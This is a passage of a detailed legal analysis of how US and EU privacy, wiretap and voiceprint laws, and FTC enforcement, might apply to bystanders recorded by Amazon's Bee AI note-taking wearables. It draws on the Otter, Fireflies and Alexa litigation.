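Otter raised the tool defence, arguing that it only provides a service directed by the account holder or meeting host. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed, including those under the federal and California wiretap laws. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes. Such allegations would satisfy either test, so the ruling helps plaintiffs even if higher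 courts reject the capability test.

Lee did dismiss the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones against Otter, but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that several plaintiffs had also failed to explain why they could reasonably expect privacy. At this early stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so nobody has yet had to prove what Otter does with the recordings.

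A newer suit, *Chamberlain v. Granola*, may be the best guide to bystander claims over Bee. Granola's note-taking app captures sound from the user's computer, so it can transcribe a meeting without a visible bot joining. The plaintiff never used Granola and alleges that another participant's copy recorded her. The complaint quotes an advertisement on Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) calls her attempt to represent other non-users a novel theory. She sued in late July 2026, and there appears to be no ruling yet.

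Amazon would have a better answer to that kind of complaint, because it gives the Frontier a light and prompts users to ask permission. But ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs in the Otter case object to a company leaving it to customers to get consent. Amazon also leaves this to Bee's users.

### Applying the tests to Bee

The result for Bee depends on which test the judge chooses and on what the user has connected.

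| Service | Does the company use the conversations for itself? | Could it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's call software | The callers did not have to show this | Yes, with a business's permission |
| Otter | Yes, according to the plaintiffs | Yes |
| Bee with nothing connected | No, according to Amazon | Perhaps, by changing its software |
| Bee connected to Amazon.com | Arguably, to sell products | Yes, with the user's permission |

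When nothing is connected to it, Bee looks a lot like a tape recorder under the extension test. The user gets the summary, and Amazon gets at most a subscription fee. Bee has also promised Pioneer buyers that it won't train AI models on their data, and training is the use that the plaintiffs in the Otter case emphasise. If Amazon keeps the same promise for the new devices, a guest would struggle to identify any purpose that is Amazon's rather than the user's.

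The capability test would be harder for Amazon, but Amazon has a defence that Google lacked. Google relied on a contract, which a company can break without changing its technology. Amazon can argue that Bee's encryption makes it technically unable to use the conversations. No court appears to have decided whether such encryption defeats the capability test, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

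A guest could reply that Amazon could change the software to use the text, because it writes the software that reads the transcripts and its servers hold each user's key for up to seven days. Amazon could answer that such a change takes several teams and leaves a public record, and that if so remote a possibility counts as capability, no cloud service could pass the test. Amazon's argument seems stronger if Korshakov described the system accurately, but a judge probably couldn't decide that at the start of the case because it depends on technical evidence. To win on this ground, Amazon might have to produce the audit reports that Bee has not published.

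The guest would also quote the privacy notice on Bee's website, which is Amazon's general notice and allows the company to use personal information "to develop or deploy our generative AI models and services". Amazon can answer that its specific promises about Bee override that general language. They probably do, but Amazon would have a better chance of winning such a case early if it published a separate notice for Bee.

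### What the shopping connection changes

Suppose the user has connected Bee to Amazon.com, and a guest at the Oakland dinner mentions wanting a better coffee grinder. If the user sees a grinder on the Amazon homepage the next day and buys it, Amazon has made a sale from something the guest said at a private dinner.

Amazon could reply that the recommendations are a service to the user like any other because the user opted in to them. But the user's permission doesn't mean the guest consented. Google's terms also let it use calls when its business customers agreed, and the judge in *Ambriz* saw that as a reason to treat Google as a third party. Amazon makes a similar exception when it promises that it can't access a customer's data "unless you choose to share it".

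If Bee's software picks the grinder inside the protected part of the server and passes only the product to Amazon's shop, the shop never receives the guest's words. This design would help Amazon argue that it did not learn what the guest said. It would help less under the extension test, because Amazon would still have used the conversation to sell something, arguably for its own benefit. The shopping connection therefore gives the guest a much stronger case than Bee's summaries alone. But the guest would first have to discover that the user had switched it on, which is unlikely without asking the user or suing.

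Deleting the audio would help Amazon less than it might help the user, because Amazon wasn't part of the dinner conversation. If a judge treats Amazon as a separate listener, it could be eavesdropping even if it doesn't keep the audio.

### Rooms, phone calls and federal law

Judges developed the two tests largely in cases about websites and phone lines, under a section of California law that covers messages sent over a wire. A dinner conversation isn't sent over a wire, so the guest would instead rely on the section against eavesdropping on confidential conversations. Both sections raise much the same question about who is listening, but a court might apply the tests somewhat differently to a device in a room.

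Calls that users record with the Eclipse resemble the earlier cases more closely. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in a California state court in July 2026, a restaurant customer relies on the separate rule for mobile and cordless calls, according to Saladrigas and colleagues. A friend whom a user recorded on a call about flight times could use the same rule against Amazon, although Amazon could still argue that the user, not Amazon, made the recording.

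Federal wiretap law is less promising for people who talk with the user, because one participant's consent is usually enough, and the user's consent would protect Amazon too. The plaintiffs in the Otter case have tried to avoid this rule by invoking the exception for recording in order to commit a crime or tort, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*. Courts have usually required a wrong separate from the recording. Secretly training AI on people's conversations might qualify, but recommending a coffee grinder at the user's request would be a weaker basis for the exception.

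The couple at the next table don't have that problem, because nobody in their conversation agreed to the recording. They would have to show that they could reasonably expect privacy and that Amazon intended to capture them. Intent would be especially hard to prove because Amazon advertises that its noise filtering ignores what doesn't matter.

A bystander could also challenge the sale of the device itself. Federal law forbids companies to sell a device if they have reason to know that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception, and California has a similar ban. These bans would cover a microphone hidden in a fake smoke detector. The claim against Amazon would almost certainly fail because the Frontier has a light and many open uses, such as recording meetings with everyone's knowledge.

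### Showing harm, and suing as a group

A plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury as well as a violation of the law. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided that tracking a woman's activity on a pet shop's website had not caused her such an injury. Aiello, in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, treats that decision as the opposite of *Ambriz*. The contrast seems overstated, because the Ninth Circuit was deciding whether the woman had been harmed, not what makes a company a third party.

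The guests in Oakland would have a stronger argument that they were harmed than someone browsing for dog food. In the Otter case, Lee accepted that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent was a plausible injury. The guests could also sue in a California state court, where the federal injury requirement doesn't apply, though Amazon could often move a large class action to federal court.

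*Popa* may matter more in class actions. In July 2026 a federal judge in California refused to let the plaintiffs in *Lewis v. Magnite* represent a class because the court would have had to examine separately whether each member had suffered an injury. Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026) describes the ruling as apparently one of the first of its kind.

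Bee's bystanders would be even harder to group into a class, because one guest might have known about the device, another only suspected it, and a third said nothing private. Amazon says it cannot read the transcripts, so it could not produce a list of bystanders either. Without a class, a lawyer would have to sue Amazon on behalf of one guest for $5,000. For that reason alone, many valid claims would probably never reach court.

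Many of the guests will also be Amazon customers. Under Amazon's privacy notice, people who use its services accept Washington law and limits on damages for "any dispute over privacy". Amazon might cite this against a guest who shops there. The argument would be weak, because the guest's shopping account has nothing to do with the dinner. But if it succeeded, it could limit the guest's damages, since a person who can't prove a loss gets at most $1,000 under Washington's recording law.

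### The Illinois voiceprint law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 offers bystanders a different kind of claim, one that doesn't depend on whether the conversation was private. The law covers voiceprints as well as fingerprints and face scans, and it lets individuals sue.

Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long. It must then get the person's written consent, called a *written release*, which can be electronic. Loevy & Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026) sets out these rules in a separate suit by six broadcasters and narrators, who allege that Amazon used their voices to train its speech models.

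Spoken consent doesn't satisfy the requirement for a written release. If the user says, "My Bee is on, is that all right?" and a friend in Chicago says yes, the friend has clearly consented under recording law but hasn't given a written release. Amazon has no obvious way to get one from the friend, who has no Bee account, and no way to get one from the couple at the next table. If the software makes voiceprints of these people, Amazon would have great difficulty complying.

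Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, unless the person's actual losses are higher. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided in *Cothron v. White Castle* that each collection was a separate violation, as Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Note-Takers, Biometric Privacy, and the Battle Over BIPA Damages* explains. Under that rule, a year of recorded weekly lunches with one friend could have cost Amazon $52,000 to $260,000. The Illinois legislature has since limited each person to a single recovery for repeated collection by the same method.

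Even with that limit, damages could be large. The plaintiffs in *Rogers* argue that a person can recover separately for each of five duties in the law, for a total of up to $25,000. A friend of a Bee user would more plausibly rely on two of them, the duty to get a release and the duty to publish a schedule for destroying voiceprints, and claim $2,000 to $10,000. Even at $1,000 each, a dozen strangers in a Chicago restaurant could together claim $12,000 over one lunch recorded by a $74.99 device. Judges may award less, but relying on that would be risky for a company.

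### Does Bee make voiceprints of other people?

Bee trains the Pioneer on its owner's voice during setup, when the owner can also consent in writing, so Amazon can easily follow that part of the law.

Sutin said that owners could train Bee to recognise other people, so by early 2025 it could almost certainly make something like a voiceprint of them too. It is much less clear whether the new devices do this without training, since Siegler's Frontier may have identified relatives only from hearing their names. Amazon does not appear to have explained how the device identified them.

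A recorder may create legal risk for the company that makes it even if it never attaches names to voices. To tell "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" in a transcript, software usually computes the same kind of numbers as a voice filter. The plaintiffs in two recent cases reject the distinction between separating voices and identifying people, though a company can reasonably draw it.

In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, Katelin Cruz sued the maker of an AI assistant that joins online meetings and transcribes them. According to the *Fireflies.ai Complaint* (2025), she attended a virtual meeting of an Illinois organisation in November 2025 at which another participant had switched Fireflies on. She alleges that it captured her voiceprint when it analysed her voice to distinguish her from the other speakers and attributed statements to her. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*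 (2026) recounts that she had no Fireflies account, had never agreed to its terms and had given no written consent. A friend recorded by a Bee wearer at lunch would be in almost exactly the same position.

According to Law360 (2025), *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* is before Judge Sue Myerscough in the federal court for central Illinois. The court does not appear to have ruled on the voiceprint question. A second plaintiff, Ethan Fricker, has filed a similar suit against Fireflies, according to Top Class Actions (2026). The voiceprint claim in the Otter case survived Lee's August ruling, which suggests that Cruz's theory is at least plausible.

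In the other case, *Delgado v. Meta*, a woman from Illinois accuses Meta of collecting voiceprints. Varona (2026), in *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, reported in June that a federal judge in California had refused to end the case in Meta's favour. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn’t Mean to Create* concludes from the case that voice data may fall under the law if a company could use them to identify someone, even if it never does. This ruling carries somewhat more weight than the one on Otter because it came at a later stage, when both sides can present evidence.

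If other judges agree, the numbers the software uses to tell speakers apart could count as voiceprints even when it deletes them after each conversation. The law forbids collecting a voiceprint without a release, no matter how briefly the software keeps it.

### Amazon's defences in Illinois

Amazon's best defence would be that Bee makes no voiceprints of bystanders, if that is true. Amazon could also argue that the voiceprints belong to the user and that Amazon never has them. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court accepted that argument for fingerprints and face scans that stayed on customers' phones, under the customers' control. Amazon could rely on *Barnett* if Bee keeps voiceprints only on the phone. If Bee's servers hold them, the argument is weaker even with encryption, because the servers also hold the key.

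The events behind a claim also generally have to take place mainly in Illinois, which is presumably why Cruz specified that she and the meeting's host were both there. A lunch in Chicago should qualify even if the servers are elsewhere, though Amazon would probably dispute that.

Amazon would find it hard to claim it didn't know about the Illinois law. According to the complaint in *Rogers*, the terms of Amazon's cloud business name the law and require customers who use certain voice services to comply with it. Amazon has also been defending an Illinois suit over Alexa's voice recognition since 2019. A plaintiff could use this history to argue that a violation was reckless, which would raise the damages from $1,000 to $5,000. When Ring introduced face recognition for its cameras in December 2025, Amazon didn't offer it in Illinois, and it could do the same with any feature that recognises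 bystanders' voices.

Voiceprint claims are also easier to bring as a group, because the same software treats every voice the same way. An Illinois state court has let Siri users sue Apple together, and the class will probably number in the millions, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026). The court thought millions of separate suits would be far worse than one class action. But people who have sat near a Bee would be much harder to find than Siri users, who have accounts with Apple.

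This could be the most dangerous claim for Amazon, but it depends on how Bee identifies people, which the friend doesn't know. The friend has a strong case if Bee makes voiceprints of other people on its servers, but no case if it identifies them only from what they call each other. The friend would need some evidence even to begin, and the app's labels on the user's phone might be the only evidence available.

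### Asking Amazon for the transcript

A bystander, such as a friend who revealed a diagnosis at dinner, might want to know what the transcript contains or have it deleted, rather than seek money.

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents, whether or not they are customers, ask a large company what personal information it has collected about them and ask it to delete information it collected from them. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to see information covers a company's inferences about a person. That would appear to include an inference in a Bee summary that a wearer's friend seemed worried about money.

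But section 1798.145 of the state's Civil Code contains an exception that fits Bee closely. Requests to see, correct or delete information do not cover information that a company "maintains on behalf of" another person. Amazon would argue that it maintains transcripts on behalf of the user, much as an email provider keeps a letter about the friend in somebody else's inbox. That is a natural reading, and the friend has no good answer to it as long as the text stays in the user's account. The argument is weaker for information that has reached Amazon's shop, because Amazon uses that information for its own recommendations.

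The exception has a sensible purpose. Without it, an abusive former partner could ask Amazon for every conversation in which the user mentioned them, and learn where the user now lives. A right to delete would also let a landlord erase a tenant's notes about a promise the landlord broke.

Encryption creates a practical obstacle too. Suppose the friend, Anna, asks Amazon for everything Bee has recorded about her. Amazon's staff can't search the transcripts for her name. Bee's software could do so while it holds the users' keys, but it would have to search every user's conversations, invading the privacy even of people who have never met her, and it would find many other Annas. Searching by voice would be more accurate, but Anna would have to supply a sample, and the software would have to make voiceprints of everyone it compared her with.

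If Anna named the user, Amazon would have to search only one account. But it would also have to confirm that this person owns a Bee, check Anna's identity, and read or disclose part of the user's archive. Amazon directs people who want to see or delete their data to its Data Privacy Queries page, but promises to act only "to the extent required by applicable law". The law probably doesn't require Amazon to do anything about a transcript in another customer's account.

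If Amazon refused, Anna could complain to California's privacy regulator or attorney general, but she couldn't sue over the refusal. The act allows private lawsuits only after certain data breaches, and generally only if the stolen data were unencrypted. If she and the user are still friends, asking the user to delete the conversation is therefore quicker and much more likely to work.

### Europe's rules

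Anna would have a better starting point under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and in many circumstances ask for its deletion, even if they have never dealt with the organisation.

The regulation does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". This *household exemption* would probably cover a user who keeps notes of dinners with friends, but it might not cover one who records a café all day. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's highest court ruled that a man's home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the public street. A Frontier that transcribes conversation at the next table similarly reaches beyond the user's household.

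The exemption protects only the user. The regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities, as its introduction makes clear. Amazon could argue that it only processes data on the user's instructions, which would leave it with fewer duties towards Anna. This would be harder to argue once conversations influence its shop's recommendations.

Encryption would help Amazon in Europe as well. An organisation that can show it can't identify a person in its data doesn't generally have to answer that person's request, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Anna could supply the user's name and the date of the dinner. Amazon would then have to consider the user's privacy alongside hers, so she might receive only her own remarks, or nothing.

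Claims under European law are mostly hypothetical for now, because Bee ships the Pioneer only within the United States and Amazon does not appear to have announced European sales of the Frontier or the Eclipse. An American could still wear one on holiday in Paris and record a waiter. The waiter would have a claim against the user under European law if the household exemption didn't apply, but it is doubtful that the law also applies to Amazon for a product it doesn't sell there.

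## What holds Amazon to its promises?

Encryption limits what Amazon's employees can read today, but Amazon writes Bee's software and its terms, and could change them. If Amazon broke a promise about Bee, government agencies could act and customers could sue. A friend recorded at lunch would have fewer options, because Amazon made its promises to the user.

The best evidence of how well these remedies work comes from Alexa and Ring. Regulators have twice made Amazon pay over recordings from people's homes, and customers have spent five years suing over Alexa with little success so far.

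### The product page and the privacy notice

The privacy page on Bee's website shows Amazon's privacy notice, last updated on 30 June 2026. The notice covers Amazon's services in general, from online orders to cameras in its stores, and does not mention Bee. Amazon's *Additional State-Specific Privacy Disclosures* (2025), which supplement the notice, are also general and took effect a year before the launch. Amazon does not appear to have published current privacy terms written for Bee.

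Bee once had its own privacy notice. BGR described the September 2025 version, which already allowed some practices that Bee's product page for the Pioneer ruled out.

| | Pioneer product page | Bee's notice, September 2025 | Amazon's notice, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI | "No AI model training with your data" | Bee may share data with "AI or machine learning services" | Amazon may use personal information to develop generative AI |
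| Selling data | "No selling or monetizing your data" | Bee had not sold data in the previous 12 months | Amazon is "not in the business of selling" it |
| Third parties | "No sharing with third parties" | Service providers, affiliates, advertisers and a buyer of the business may receive data | Service providers, ad companies and a buyer of the business may receive data |

The clearest conflict is over third parties. Bee promised not to share "your data" with them. Taken literally, that was impossible, because Bee had to give customers' addresses to someone to deliver their wristbands. Bee presumably meant that it would not share conversations.

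Bee's sharing of data for advertising is harder to excuse. Bee disclosed in its notice that it had "shared" limited data with advertisers to make ads more relevant and measure how well they worked. Amazon describes its own practice in almost the same words. Amazon gives ad companies an identifier, such as a code derived from an email address, but not the customer's name or specific purchases. Bee was therefore probably sharing data with third parties to advertise its own product, rather than passing on recorded conversations, but it was still sharing data.

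### Which conflicts encryption resolves

Amazon's notice also lets the company use personal information for recommendations and release that information when it believes this is appropriate to comply with the law. These permissions have little effect on transcripts as long as Amazon can't read them and the user hasn't connected Bee to Alexa or the shop.

Encrypting conversations still leaves Amazon with some information about them. Amazon lists location, connectivity, errors and "when a device is in use" among the data it collects automatically. The developer of *Bee*, still named as Bluush in the App Store listing, declares there that the app may link location, contact information, identifiers and diagnostics to the user's identity.

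That declaration does not list conversations, which is consistent with Amazon's promise because Apple generally counts data as collected only if the developer or its partners can access it. But by the same definition, Amazon can apparently see some location data. It might therefore know that a user switched on a Frontier at seven on Friday evening, and roughly where, without reading the dinner conversation. A guest who later sued could find such a record useful.

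Encryption does least to resolve the conflict over training, because software can train a model on text that no person reads. Bee's models already process readable transcripts inside protected servers. In principle, Bee could train another model there and export only the trained model. Amazon could then truthfully say that nobody had read the transcripts, even though language models sometimes reproduce phrases from their training data.

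There is no evidence that Bee does this. But the promise not to train on customers' data protects customers and the people they talk to in a way that the promise about access does not. Bee made the promise about training to Pioneer buyers, but perhaps not to buyers of the new devices.

### If Amazon changes its mind

In the notice, Amazon pledges not to significantly weaken its protection of information it has already collected unless the affected customers agree. If Amazon decided in 2028 to train models on Bee transcripts, the pledge would protect the lunches a user recorded with a friend in 2026 and 2027, but not those recorded after the change. The user could give up protection for the earlier recordings, probably by tapping "accept" in the app, and Amazon would not need to ask the friend.

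Amazon might have to follow much the same rule even without the pledge. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The FTC had accused the company of renting out customers' information after promising not to, and then applying a weaker privacy policy to data it had already collected.

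If Amazon sold Bee, the buyer might not be bound by Bee's strongest promises. According to the notice, when Amazon sells a business, customer information normally goes with it but "remains subject to the promises made in any pre-existing Privacy Notice". Bee's strongest promises are on product pages and in announcements, so a buyer might argue that this protection doesn't cover them. The buyer would also control the software that reads the transcripts.

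Customers faced similar uncertainty when Amazon bought Bee. Amazon told the press that it "cares deeply" about privacy, but SiliconANGLE noted that it did not promise to keep Bee's policy of not storing audio. The podcaster Leo Laporte deleted his account and six months of data, according to Security Boulevard. Amazon repeated the promise not to store audio in January and again at the launch, so the fear that it would drop the policy has not come true.

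### What regulators can do

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The claim "Not even Amazon can access your data" is a good target for such a case because it is specific and investigators could test it.

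The closest precedent is the FTC's 2020 case against Zoom, the video call company. The FTC accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. Zoom agreed to a security programme and regular outside assessments, but paid no fine. Amazon has worded its promises more carefully and keeps its copies of users' keys inside protected servers, but the phrase "keys only you control" could still face the same objection.

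The lack of a fine was normal because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of winning refunds in court. The agency can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if a company breaks an existing FTC order or certain rules, which is why Amazon's earlier settlements are important.

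Bystanders have more to gain from the FTC's power over *unfair* practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2021 the FTC used this power to ban the maker of SpyFone from the surveillance business. Its app let buyers secretly monitor other people's phones, so the FTC was protecting people who were not the company's customers.

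The Frontier is very different from SpyFone, because it has a light and many users will tell their friends about it. The FTC would struggle to show that the device causes substantial injury, and would have to weigh any injury against the benefits to people who can't remember conversations without it. A bystander can report a problem to the FTC, but can't force it to investigate and can't sue under the same law.

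State attorneys general enforce similar laws and can often seek penalties for each violation. Some can also enforce laws that private citizens can't. Texas, for example, requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing their voiceprints for a commercial purpose. Only the attorney general can sue under that law, for up to $25,000 per violation, so if Bee made a voiceprint of a stranger in an Austin restaurant, that person couldn't sue under it.

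### The Alexa and Ring settlements

In 2023 Amazon paid $25 million to settle a case that the FTC and the Justice Department brought over Alexa. The agencies alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and sometimes kept the transcripts when parents asked it to delete recordings. Amazon disagreed with the claims and denied breaking the law.

The allegation about transcripts is relevant to Bee. If Bee kept a fact about a friend after the user deleted the conversation it came from, Amazon's promise that customers can delete their data might be deceptive in much the same way.

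Amazon now warns Alexa customers that deletion can take time, that it may use the data to personalise Alexa until deletion finishes, and that copies it can no longer link to the customer may remain. Bee promised Pioneer buyers much more, saying that deletions were "permanent and immediate".

The $25 million was a penalty under a children's privacy law that applies to services for children and to other services whose operators know they are collecting a child's data. That law fits Bee poorly, because Amazon makes Bee for adults and, if it can't read the transcripts, can hardly know that one includes a visiting eight-year-old's words. Encryption keeps Amazon's staff from reading those words, but it may also mean that Amazon has no duty to ask the child's parents for consent.

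Amazon's sales in 2022 were about $514 billion, so the penalty equaled about 26 minutes of sales. The terms of the settlement may matter more than the money, because Amazon agreed not to misrepresent how it handles voice and location data, and breaking that agreement could lead to much larger penalties. But the FTC wrote the order with Alexa in mind, and it is unclear whether the order covers Bee.

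In the Ring case, also from 2023, the FTC alleged that Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and that one employee had viewed thousands of videos from women's cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to improve its privacy controls and pay $5.8 million for refunds. Ring said it had fixed the problems itself years before the FTC began to investigate. Some of the conduct predated Amazon's purchase of Ring in 2018.

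Bee's encryption would help most against this kind of abuse by curious employees. The refunds were for Ring's customers and did nothing for guests their cameras had filmed.

In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case about how it signed people up for Prime and made cancelling difficult. That is a hundred times the Alexa penalty, but the case relied on a law about online subscriptions, not privacy. Levine (2026) reports in *FTC Amazon Prime Settlement* that a revised order raised the limit on refunds from $51 to $200 and that customers receive the remaining payments automatically. The FTC can therefore get money to customers without each of them suing, at least when it has a suitable law.

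### The Echo setting that disappeared

Until March 2025, owners of three Echo models could have their requests processed on the speaker instead of in Amazon's cloud. Amazon then removed the option and sent every request to its servers. It emailed the affected customers and said very few had used the setting, according to Washington University in St. Louis.

Amazon's reason was that the speakers weren't powerful enough to run the large AI models behind the new Alexa+. Customers could still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but they then lost Voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking. Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at the university, objected to the lack of transparency about what happens to people's data and said Apple gives users more control.

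Removing a setting is different from breaking a promise, and the pledge about past data probably wouldn't have prevented the removal, because the change applied to new requests. Amazon could make a similar change to Bee. If a future feature needed the servers to hold keys for 30 days instead of seven, Amazon might announce the change and leave users to accept it or stop using the device.

### When customers sue

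Amazon's conditions of use, which govern customers' privacy disputes, used to require that these disputes go to private arbitration. Amazon dropped that requirement in 2021, after lawyers filed about 75,000 arbitration demands, many for Echo owners who complained about recordings.

The main court case, *Garner v. Amazon*, began in June 2021. It concerns "false wakes", when a smart speaker wrongly detects its wake word and records a conversation. In 2022 Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed wiretap claims by people who had registered their own devices, because they had agreed to the recording (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed*, 2022).

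The customers did better under Washington's Consumer Protection Act. In July 2025 Lasnik let them sue as a nationwide class, which ConsumerAffairs put at tens of millions of people. Amazon denied wrongdoing and asked an appeals court to review the decision. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class* (2025), Amazon argued that the class might include people who suffered no injury, and that it tells customers it keeps recordings.

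Then, on 31 March 2026, Lasnik dismissed the consumer protection claim. In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he reasoned that Amazon had disclosed false wakes when people registered their devices and had explained some of its other practices in its published FAQs. The FAQs counted even if customers hadn't accepted them, because they were easy to find and clearly written.

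Lasnik assumed, for the sake of argument, that Amazon had misled customers about deletion. The claim still failed, because none of the plaintiffs had tried to delete their recordings. They also offered no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading, so they couldn't show the statements had caused them any loss.

A Frontier buyer could avoid some of these problems. Amazon advertises privacy as a main feature, so a buyer could plausibly testify that they read the promise and paid $74.99 because of it. Amazon would also find it harder to rely on a disclosure elsewhere, because a general notice can supply a detail that an advertisement leaves out but can't easily make up for a specific false claim.

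The customers have asked Lasnik to reinstate their claim, and Amazon opposed the request on 15 May 2026, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. He does not appear to have ruled on it yet. Unless he changes his mind or an appeals court reverses him, the class action has failed and only a few people's individual claims remain.

The suit did force Amazon to reveal a good deal. After the 2023 FTC settlement, the court ordered it to hand over potentially millions of documents, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), an account by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the firms suing. Law360 reports that in 2024 Lasnik also ordered Amazon to return documents it had improperly withheld as confidential legal advice. The evidence included the rate of false wakes. An Alexa device checks for its wake word about 2.4 million times a month and is wrong about once in a million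 checks, so it makes two or three accidental recordings a month.

Plaintiffs have done better in a separate class action over voiceprints, where a federal judge has certified a class of Illinois residents for whom Amazon created an Alexa Voice ID since June 2014. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) lists a mediation date of 29 October 2026 and reports no settlement as of 7 October.

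### When the person recorded isn't the customer

Some of the plaintiffs in *Garner* lived with an Alexa device that somebody else had registered. Amazon lost on their part of the case, which is the closest any court has come to considering the position of a Bee user's friend.

Amazon argued that the person who registered the device had accepted its terms for "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". Lasnik rejected this because using a device that someone else bought doesn't imply agreement to the buyer's contract. The same reasoning should protect a friend recorded at lunch, who doesn't even use the Bee.

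But Michael McNealy lost his claim because he and his wife had bought their first Alexa device together and he had let her set it up for both of them. A husband who helps choose a Bee and asks his wife to set it up for the household could be in the same position. Two others, including Kaeli Garner herself, lost because they had registered devices of their own. Someone who owns a Bee may therefore find it harder to sue over a friend's.

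Lorlie Tesoriero can sue under Washington law only over false wakes from before the lawsuit. Lasnik held that she had consented from then on, because by the time she sued she knew the device could record her by accident, and she kept living with it. By the same reasoning, a friend who finds out about the Bee and keeps coming to lunch may be able to sue over past recordings but not later ones.

After nearly five years, the ruling let Tesoriero and two others, from Florida and Maryland, continue with their wiretap claims. They must pursue them individually, because Lasnik had refused to let the unregistered people sue as a class. The ruling did not decide whether Amazon owes them anything.

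A bystander who sued to enforce the promises would have a harder time. Washington's Consumer Protection Act doesn't require the person suing to be a customer, as the state's highest court decided in *Panag v. Farmers* (2009), but it does require that the deceptive practice injured their "business or property". The bystander bought nothing and probably never read Amazon's advertising.

Washington's 2023 health data law has the same limit. It protects people whether or not they are customers, and covers information that a company infers about their health. A friend in Seattle who mentioned a diabetes diagnosis might therefore be protected. But private suits under that law go through the Consumer Protection Act, so the friend would have to show harm such as a lost job, and embarrassment would not be enough.

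### How far Alexa's history applies to Bee

Amazon usually answers criticism of Alexa by saying that customers have control. It points out that the microphone button cuts power to the microphone, and that customers can delete their voice history and decide whether staff may review recordings. Bee's users have similar control over when the device is on, but the two systems handle what they record very differently.

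| | Alexa on an Echo speaker | Bee |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A wake word or a button | A button |
| What it is meant to capture | A request to the device | Conversations between people |
| Audio | Amazon saves it unless the customer chooses otherwise | Amazon says it deletes the audio after processing |
| Text | Amazon can read it, and people review a small sample | Amazon says nobody there can read it |
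| Training AI | Amazon trains its models on requests | Bee promised Pioneer buyers not to |

Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* states that the company "records, processes, and retains" what people say to Alexa. Most of the complaints about Alexa arose because Amazon keeps these recordings, which can then reach reviewers or remain after a parent asks Amazon to delete them. If Bee works as Amazon claims, its design prevents much of this.

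Bee captures far more of what other people say than an Alexa speaker does. The speaker records a private conversation a few times a month, when it wakes by mistake. A Bee is meant to record conversations for as long as it is on. Amazon argued in *Garner* that it didn't intend Alexa's false wakes. It couldn't easily say the same about recording a friend's conversation with a Bee user, and would have to rely on the user having pressed the button.

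Bee's privacy protections could also make such a case harder to prove. Lasnik wrote that deciding whether Alexa had captured private conversations would require examining the recordings one by one, which is possible because Amazon kept them. A friend who sued over a Bee would have no audio to examine, and Amazon says it can't open the transcripts. The evidence would be on the user's phone, where the user could delete it before the friend knew it existed.
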